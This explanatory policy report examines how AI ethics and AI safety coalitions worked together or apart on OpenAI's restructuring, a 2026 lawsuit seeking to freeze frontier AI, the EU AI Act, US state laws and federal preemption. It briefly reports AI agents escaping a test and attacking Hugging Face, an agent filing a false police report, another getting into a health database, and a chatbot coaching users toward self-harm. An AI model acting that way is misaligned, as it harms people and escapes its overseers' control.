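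The subpoenas took up small organisations' time and left them with legal fees, and one watchdog, the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover it afterwards. The subpoenas also embarrassed OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then a senior safety researcher there, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Neither coalition gave up. Calvin signed an assessment of the restructuring weeks later, and EyesOnOpenAI was still sending requests to Bonta in 2026.

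### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general agreed not to object in exchange for 20 concessions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares these concessions with the original plan. The table compares the main results with what each coalition had wanted.

| Demand | Coalition | Result |
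|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Not for Private Gain | Only in decisions on safety and security |
| The nonprofit keeps control | Not for Private Gain | It appoints the company's directors and can halt a model's release, but does not manage the business |
| Investors' profits stay capped | Not for Private Gain | No cap |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | Not for Private Gain | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and help, a safer project that is close to AGI | Not for Private Gain | The company adopted the charter containing this promise, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
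| The public gets full value for the charity's assets | EyesOnOpenAI | A 26% stake worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The nonprofit's safety and security committee has the power to halt a release, even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The weakness is that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule a company they ran themselves. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit.

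EyesOnOpenAI got much less than it wanted. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, its chief executive spoke of "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets", roughly what the whole company was worth that April. The nonprofit's stake was worth less than half of that, but more than the $30 billion discussed in January. The nonprofit also has a right to more shares, but only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed.

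Ethics advocates also care whether the committee could stop a model for making teenagers dependent on it, or for discriminating, but outsiders cannot tell from the settlement. In September 2025, days after the Raines sued over their son's death, Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. But the agreement defines "safety and security" largely by what the committee does, and the document describing the committee's powers is not public.

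It is hard to say how much the coalitions contributed, because Bonta was already investigating before the April petition and Musk was in court. The best evidence of their influence is that several concessions, including the charter, closely match requests in the April letter. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter one of the key concessions.

The critics then reacted to the result in different ways. Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin and one other safety lawyer wrote that it went against OpenAI's mission but was "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, and they listed signs of progress to watch for. None of the three ethics advocates who had signed the letter signed this assessment. Public Citizen called the new structure "impermissible".

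As OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, EyesOnOpenAI kept trying to get Bonta to revisit his agreement, according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition also wanted him to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, the journalist Lia Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. EyesOnOpenAI therefore stayed together after a partial defeat. Not for Private Gain kept its small core of organisers, but there is no sign that its wider list of signers acted together again.

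On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and its nonprofit over a different matter. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and tests experimental models. He is suing under unfair-competition and nuisance law, not charity law. The attack also exposed a limit of the settlement, because the committee's strongest stated power is to halt a release and OpenAI had not released these models.

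### The suit to freeze frontier AI

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXSI. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which works to hold technology companies accountable; Public Citizen; Heat Initiative, a child-safety group; and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose main concern is advanced AI. One of their lawyers is Tyler Whitmer, an organiser of Not for Private Gain.

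California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. A private plaintiff who wins can get an order to stop a practice, but not damages. The complaint names five unlawful practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AGI or superintelligence
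- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers public health or interferes with people's use of their property. The property in this case includes computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

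Much of the evidence comes from 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face, then describes other incidents, including an AI agent sending a false report to Philadelphia's police and another getting into an Australian health database. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Safety advocates have cited such remarks for years to show that the danger is real, and in court the remarks can also serve as evidence that the companies knew of the risk and carried on.

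The nonprofits want a court order with two prohibitions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The companies could not develop or deploy any system more capable than their best one on the day of the filing, and they could not let AI conduct or direct research into more capable systems by itself. The 2023 pause letter asked for a six-month pause, while this order would be compulsory and have no fixed end. It would bind only these five developers, so a Chinese laboratory could carry on.

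### Does diverted work count as an injury?

Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models.

California courts recognise this argument. In 2023 the state's supreme court let a doctors' association pursue a case against the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to a policy that threatened its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. An organisation that set aside other projects to respond to rogue AI agents could fit this rule well. A group founded to warn about advanced AI may find it harder to show that it diverted staff time, because such work was already its job. Safety advocates therefore have a legal reason to want partners who usually work on other issues.

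Proving an injury would only get the nonprofits into court. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the freeze will be much harder to win. He objects that they treat not fully understanding a model as the same thing as being unable to control it. Nobody can predict with complete certainty how an aircraft or a drug will behave either, yet regulators approve both. A judge may also think Congress should make a decision of this size.

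Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). None had filed a defence by 13 November, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. Several of the companies also face a separate suit, in which customers accuse Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. A court order in the first suit would let them slow down without such an agreement.

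### One filing or a lasting alliance?

Three of the four plaintiffs, including Public Citizen, already had a connection before the suit because they had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. Public Citizen had been challenging OpenAI for almost three years, and Encode had listed it as a partner on bills against sexual deepfakes. Whitmer's work on both cases also links them. These organisations seem to belong to a network whose members team up in different combinations as opportunities arise.

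The suit is weaker evidence of an alliance between AI ethics and AI safety. All five practices in the complaint are safety concerns, and none involves discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. A court could grant both prohibitions without changing how companies use their existing models.

State officials have combined the two sets of concerns more fully. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. In the same suits, they want a court to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Florida's attorney general, who sued in June over harm to children, asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it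 had more safeguards, though the July attack may have been the main reason.

The nonprofits' alliance has not yet suffered a defeat or received an offer from a company. A company that wanted to divide the nonprofits could propose new protections for children, as OpenAI did with Common Sense Media in January 2026. Such an offer would matter greatly to Heat Initiative but do little for the Alliance for Secure AI.

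## Can one law cover both civil rights and catastrophic risk?

Legislators can put civil-rights protections and rules for the most advanced models in one omnibus law, or pass a separate law for each. The European Union combined them in its AI Act, while American states have mostly passed separate laws. Both approaches have brought some protections of each kind into force, but broad rules on how organisations use AI to make decisions about people have had more trouble than rules for advanced models.

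### What each design does to a coalition

Suppose a bill required employers to check hiring software for discrimination and AI companies to test whether their models help people build weapons. Civil-rights groups and safety groups would each have a reason to support the whole bill, because neither half could pass without the other. But employers would fight the first half and AI companies the second, so the bill would face two sets of opponents. Opponents could also try to split its supporters by offering to accept one half if the sponsors dropped the other.

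Two separate bills would each have fewer opponents but also fewer supporters. If one failed, the other could still pass, but a group whose bill passed first might lose interest in its partner's.

### How both groups shaped the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few, regulate "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and leave most alone. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that powers chatbots.

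On 30 November 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and more than 100 other organisations published a joint statement, announced in EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Its nine demands all concerned rights, access, the environment or accountability. The signers wanted bans on emotion recognition, AI that predicts crime, and remote biometric identification in public places. They also wanted anyone using a high-risk system to first assess its effect on fundamental rights, and people affected by its decisions to have a right to an explanation.

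The Future of Life Institute also signed. Among the signers listed in Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, it seems to be the only organisation whose main concern was extreme risk. The institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models, but none of the demands dealt with them. The signers called their text a "baseline agreement" that did not limit anyone's own position, so the institute could support it and lobby for its other aims separately. It had begun working in Brussels that May and coordinated with other technology groups there.

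Ethics researchers later asked for rules on general-purpose models as well. In April 2023, two weeks after rejecting the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, Timnit Gebru joined the leaders of the AI Now Institute in arguing that developers of such models should not be able to pass responsibility to the businesses that use them. More than 50 experts and organisations signed their policy brief. There is no sign that they coordinated with the Future of Life Institute, but both groups were making the same request to European negotiators. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace binding duties for these models with self-regulation.

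The Act became law in 2024. The signers of the 2021 statement got part of what they wanted:

- Police may not use live facial recognition in public, but there are exceptions, such as searching for a missing person.
- The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools.
- The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on someone's profile or personality.
- Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must carry out rights assessments, but an ordinary private employer need not.

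Safety advocates' main gain was a set of duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of all general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, which partly meets a demand Gebru and colleagues made in their reply to the pause letter.

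The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. But the code of practice, which most developers use to show that they comply, requires them to always assess only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the drafters later made it optional. A developer could therefore follow the code without setting any limit on how biased its model may be.

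### What the EU delayed in 2026

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The table shows where the main provisions stood in early December.

| Provision | Main concern | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including social scoring | Ethics | In force since February 2025 |
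| Two new bans, on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | Ethics | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Ethics | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessments | Ethics | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Both | Delayed from August 2027 to August 2028 |
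| Staff training in AI | Both | Weakened in July 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and synthetic media | Both | In force since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for some older systems |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | Safety | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

Ethics advocates therefore lost much more than safety advocates. The dates for the duties on advanced models did not change, and the European Commission's AI Office can now enforce those duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's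 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The official reason for the delay was that the EU was not ready. Companies were supposed to show compliance with the high-risk rules by following technical standards that the Commission requested in 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. National governments were late too. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority it should contact, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

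The duties for models avoided these problems because one office in Brussels enforces them, using a code of practice instead of standards. But that office is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in its model evaluation unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

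The delay could also have lasting effects. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A vendor that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could apparently keep selling the same version for years without checking whether the program marks down women. The delay gives vendors 16 more months to bring such products to market, though systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

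Ethics advocates did gain the two new bans, which carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The amendments also let more organisations process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. A lender that is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot easily tell whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, but every such exception puts more sensitive data at risk.

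In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the amendments. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much of companies and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU postponed the rules instead of fixing them. If many legislators come to agree with her, they may cut back the rules before they apply.

### Order 14110 and Canada's failed bill

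President Biden signed executive order 14110 in October 2023. On the ethics side, it directed federal agencies to enforce civil-rights law against biased algorithms and to advise landlords and government contractors on avoiding discrimination. It also led to rules requiring agencies to either test AI that affected people's rights or stop using it. On the safety side, it required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, how they protected it, and what they found when they tried to make it cause harm.

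President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so both groups lost at once, though parts of each half survived. That April, his budget office issued new rules that still required agencies to do tests and impact assessments for the most consequential uses of AI. The government also kept its AI Safety Institute but dropped "safety" from the name. Developers, however, no longer had to report on their largest models. The order's weakness was its legal form more than its breadth, because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

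In 2022, Canada's government included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in a larger privacy bill. The Act covered biased outputs and other harm from "high-impact" systems, and the government later proposed adding general-purpose models. Yoshua Bengio urged Parliament to pass it quickly. Many civil-society groups wanted the government to withdraw it and start again, because officials had barely consulted the public before writing it and had left most details to later regulations. The government had tried to satisfy both groups with one text but had not brought them together to write it. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

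### SB 1047, for and against

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, dealt only with catastrophic risk. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

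AI safety advocates strongly supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and Encode co-sponsored it, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. They argued that companies had already promised to test their models and that the law would hold them to it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead, although some of its former safety researchers supported it.

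Opinion was more divided among people who worked on present harms and corporate power. The third co-sponsor was the California arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The bill would have created a public computing cluster so that researchers and small companies would depend less on the largest companies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill. But Mozilla feared that it would discourage developers from releasing open models, whose later uses they cannot control. No prominent ethics research organisation sponsored the bill.

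Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored discrimination and deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

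An omnibus bill would have answered this objection but probably would not have saved SB 1047. A bill against algorithmic discrimination by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had died in the state Senate a month earlier after heavy opposition from business. A combined bill would have faced the opponents of both.

### The frontier laws that followed

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. Under the law, in force since 1 January 2026, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish certain employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require audits or impose a general duty to take reasonable care. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California arm sponsored this bill too, so the core of the SB 1047 coalition stayed together after that bill was vetoed.

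New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after getting legislators to agree to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of those in the bill the legislature had passed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened a registration website for developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

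The RAISE Act overlaps little with civil-rights law. Under its definitions, a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The harm from a model that rejected a million women's job applications would not qualify. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see the reports. Ethics advocates could reasonably object to that secrecy, since they have long wanted outsiders to be able to hold companies to account.

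Illinois passed a stronger law in 2026 that also requires independent audits (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

### Colorado's anti-discrimination law

Colorado tried to regulate civil rights harms separately from catastrophic risk. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. The law would have required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems' effects.

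The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and in 2025 legislators postponed it to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Within weeks the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which repeals "significant portions" of the original, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Even so, the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch testified for the replacement (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), perhaps because it preferred a weaker law to one that a court might strike down.

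The new law, described in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), is mainly about notice and explanation. If software helps an employer reject a woman's application, the employer must tell her what part the software played and how to use her rights. She can have a wrong date or qualification corrected, but not the software's score. Ordinary discrimination law still protects her, but the employer no longer has to check the software for bias before using it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

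California has relied on regulators for this kind of protection. Since October 2025, its civil-rights rules have made clear that employers are responsible when automated systems discriminate. From January 2027, its privacy rules will let people opt out of some fully automated decisions or appeal to a human. Illinois has banned discriminatory AI in employment since January 2026, and New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

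### Which design got both into force?

The table compares the results in early December 2026. It leaves out chatbot laws such as Adam's Law.

| Place | Design | Ethics protections | Safety protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Omnibus | Bans in force; high-risk rules due in December 2027 | In force |
| United States, order 14110 | Omnibus | Revoked; reduced rules for agencies remain | Revoked |
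| Canada | Omnibus | Never passed | Never passed |
| California | Separate | Employment rules in force; wider rules due in January 2027 | In force |
| Illinois | Separate | Employment law in force | Due in 2027 |
| New York | Separate | Hiring audits in New York City only | Due in January 2027 |
| Colorado | Separate | Notice and explanation due in January 2027 | None |

Only the European Union and California have rules on both civil rights and catastrophic risk in force, the EU through a single law and California through separate ones. The EU's rules are stronger. It has banned some uses of AI and can take a dangerous model off the market, while California mostly makes developers publish their plans and report incidents. But the EU's law is the only one of the three omnibus attempts to survive. Separate laws have been easier to pass, though Congress or the president could still try to override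 them.

The number of organisations a law binds may matter more than whether it covers both kinds of harm. The RAISE Act's heaviest duties apply only to the handful of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, that use AI for important decisions, which gave many more organisations a reason to resist it. The EU's high-risk rules are similarly broad. The civil-rights laws that took effect more easily, in Illinois and New York City, cover only employment.

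Putting both sets of rules in one law also did less to unite the two groups than the law's supporters might have hoped. In 2026 European legislators postponed the high-risk rules but left the duties for advanced models unchanged, so safety advocates had nothing of their own to lose. If companies ask for another delay before December 2027, ethics advocates will need allies willing to defend rules they do not need themselves. The Future of Life Institute did that in 2021, when it signed a statement containing none of its own demands.

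## Why did both groups oppose federal preemption of state AI laws?

Almost every binding American rule on AI that either group has won comes from a state or a city. Federal preemption, a national rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter, could therefore cancel protections for job applicants, children and consumers as well as the rules for frontier models. In 2025 organisations from both groups twice helped keep it out of federal law. Since then, members of Congress have offered safety standards in exchange for preemption, and AI safety advocates have much more reason to accept than AI ethics advocates do.

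### Floors, ceilings and bans

The US Constitution places federal law above state law, so Congress can limit what states do. It can set a floor that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, or a ceiling that stops states from demanding more than federal law does. It can also forbid state rules without writing any of its own.

Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, and that following fifty sets of rules could be expensive, especially for small firms. In January 2026, a group of organisations asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a national framework, saying they wanted "a single, predictable standard" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

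Opponents of preemption reply that states have kept their laws consistent. This is largely true for frontier models, since New York changed its law to resemble California's, but less so for automated decisions about people, where Colorado, Illinois and New York City all have different rules.

Preemption drew varied opponents because it put many kinds of state and local law at risk. In a letter against it, Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, cited Tennessee's protection for people's voices and likenesses, Utah's rules on mental-health chatbots, New York City's audits of hiring tools and California's law on frontier models.

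### The fight in 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", according to the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. It also covered laws on automated decision systems, such as hiring software. Laws that treat AI like anything else, including ordinary discrimination law, would have survived. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who calls himself "an AI safety guy", later wrote that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing" (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

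Within days, forty attorneys general and 141 organisations objected to the moratorium. The organisations, which included civil-rights groups and Google's employee union, signed a letter that Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, helped to organise. In June, 260 state legislators from both parties sent their own letter. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, which he thought was too blunt.

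Senate rules limit what a budget bill can contain, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. On 29 June he agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, has many musicians worried about AI imitations. Under it, the ban would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses.

The exemptions could have won over two groups of opponents, but an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any exempt law. Children's advocates rejected the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium.

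The vote was less decisive than it looks. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the deal failed, and a year later he was negotiating another bill to override state laws.

In November, President Trump asked Congress to try again, and Republican leaders looked for room in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The opponents returned too:

- In a letter organised by Demand Progress (2025), the signers warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public".
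- Attorneys general warned of scams, chatbots that feed delusions, and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).
- A group of 280 state lawmakers argued that a freeze would stifle new ideas about policy, *State lawmakers beg Congress to let them keep regulating AI* reported.

A 2 December letter from whistleblower advocates (Transparency International U.S., 2025) combined the two groups' concerns most closely. The signers cited Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs, but that no employee would have had legal protection for telling outsiders. They also warned that preemption would remove safety standards for AI.

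The defence bill's text, released on 7 December, did not include preemption. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Four days later, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so those laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the ethics organisations missing from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, has contested every attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

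### Who organised the opposition?

Demand Progress gathered unions, consumer groups and civil-rights organisations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, worked mainly with state lawmakers and received money from safety-focused donors, some linked to effective altruism. Many Republicans joined for their own reasons, such as states' rights or distrust of large technology companies.

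The two organisations seem to have run parallel campaigns in 2025, with separate letters and different signers, and they did not need to work together more closely. This was a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, because someone who feared biased hiring software and someone who feared an AI-designed virus could both ask senators to delete the same paragraph. The opposition also lasted. Many of its members turned down Blackburn's compromise, won in July, and opposed preemption again in November and in 2026.

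### Safety standards in exchange for preemption

By June 2026 supporters of preemption were offering federal rules in exchange. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown unprecedented hacking abilities that spring, and some officials who had dismissed safety concerns were now worried. On 2 June OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent state laws into federal law (Khan (2026)). Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The table compares the main proposals with the 2025 moratorium.

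| Proposal | New federal rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | No enforcement of AI-specific laws for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and independent audits for the largest developers | Three-year ban on laws "specifically regulating" the development of models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, with revised rules on audits and reporting | Narrower preemption |
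| Senate talks, September 2026 | A duty to guard against catastrophic risks; power to block unsafe models | Overridden, though the negotiators had published no text |
| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, fines and emergency power to stop dangerous models | States may go further |

The Great American AI Act would have fined developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock gives good reasons for preferring federal rules on frontier models. Under Illinois's law, for example, companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards, and demand more than the brief safety plan xAI published to comply with California's law.

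But the draft would have overridden more than laws on frontier AI. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would cancel a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Gebru and colleagues had asked for both kinds of rule in 2023. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly also have voided Colorado's new law on AI in important decisions, some of California's rules on automated decisions, and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

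The sponsors said states could still regulate how people use AI, but a company often has to change how it builds a model to change what the model does. If a state required a tenant-screening program to treat Black and white applicants alike, a vendor that had to retrain the program to comply could argue that the state was regulating development.

Courts might well agree. Bullock points to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. Ordinary discrimination law would still protect the tenants, because the draft exempted general laws. The rules at risk were those written specifically for AI, such as a duty to tell applicants what part a program played in the decision.

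More than 130 organisations asked Congress to reject the draft on 18 June, in a letter organised by Demand Progress (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026)). Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* gives the full text. The signers cited both racial bias in lending and biological weapons. They also argued that preemption could deter states from enforcing their laws even without a court ruling in its favour, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years fighting a rich company over the meaning of "development".

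This is one of the clearest alliances between the two groups. The signers included the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which were both absent from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, along with the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the safety-focused Alliance for Secure AI. ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm did not sign, though ARI opposed the draft separately. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake".

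### Why the exchange can split the coalition

Every member of the coalition would have lost something under the 2025 moratorium and gained nothing. Under the 2026 offers, a safety organisation would trade state rules on frontier models for federal ones that might be stronger, while a civil-rights organisation would give up state rules on automated decisions and get nothing in return.

A narrower bill could override only the state laws on frontier models. Bullock calls this "one-to-one" preemption and predicts that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community, as well as many child-safety advocates, would support it or stay neutral. The bill would leave in place the state laws that civil-rights organisations support, but their allies would then have what they wanted and might not join them in later campaigns.

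Bullock's prediction is one insider's judgement, but the reaction to the FRONTIER Act supports it. Obernolte and Trahan introduced this revised bill in July with narrower preemption. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Encode's Nathan Calvin found it "meaningfully better" than the draft, though he said important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also praised it, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* presents these comments as praise from a "broad coalition" and quotes no civil-rights organisation. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

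### The letter of 16 September

By September, Thune, Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. It would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz said the bill was about catastrophic risks, such as biological and nuclear threats.

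Twenty organisations and five individuals responded with a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They made three main demands:

1. The government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent auditors must evaluate advanced models, and companies must not be able to opt out.
3. Federal rules must be a floor, so that states can add to them.

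The signers included most of the prominent safety organisations that had not signed the June letter, along with Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Demand Progress's campaigning arm. Eight of the 20 signers, counting one affiliate, had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and eight had signed the June letter. The two campaigns of 2025 had grown closer, since ARI and Demand Progress had now signed the same text.

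The text is mostly about safety. The signers wrote that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They listed chatbot rules for children and whistleblower protection among "other important measures" that deserve attention, and did not mention discrimination. AI Now, Data & Society and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had all signed in June, did not sign this time. The organisers may not have invited them, but the text gave them little reason to join beyond its third demand.

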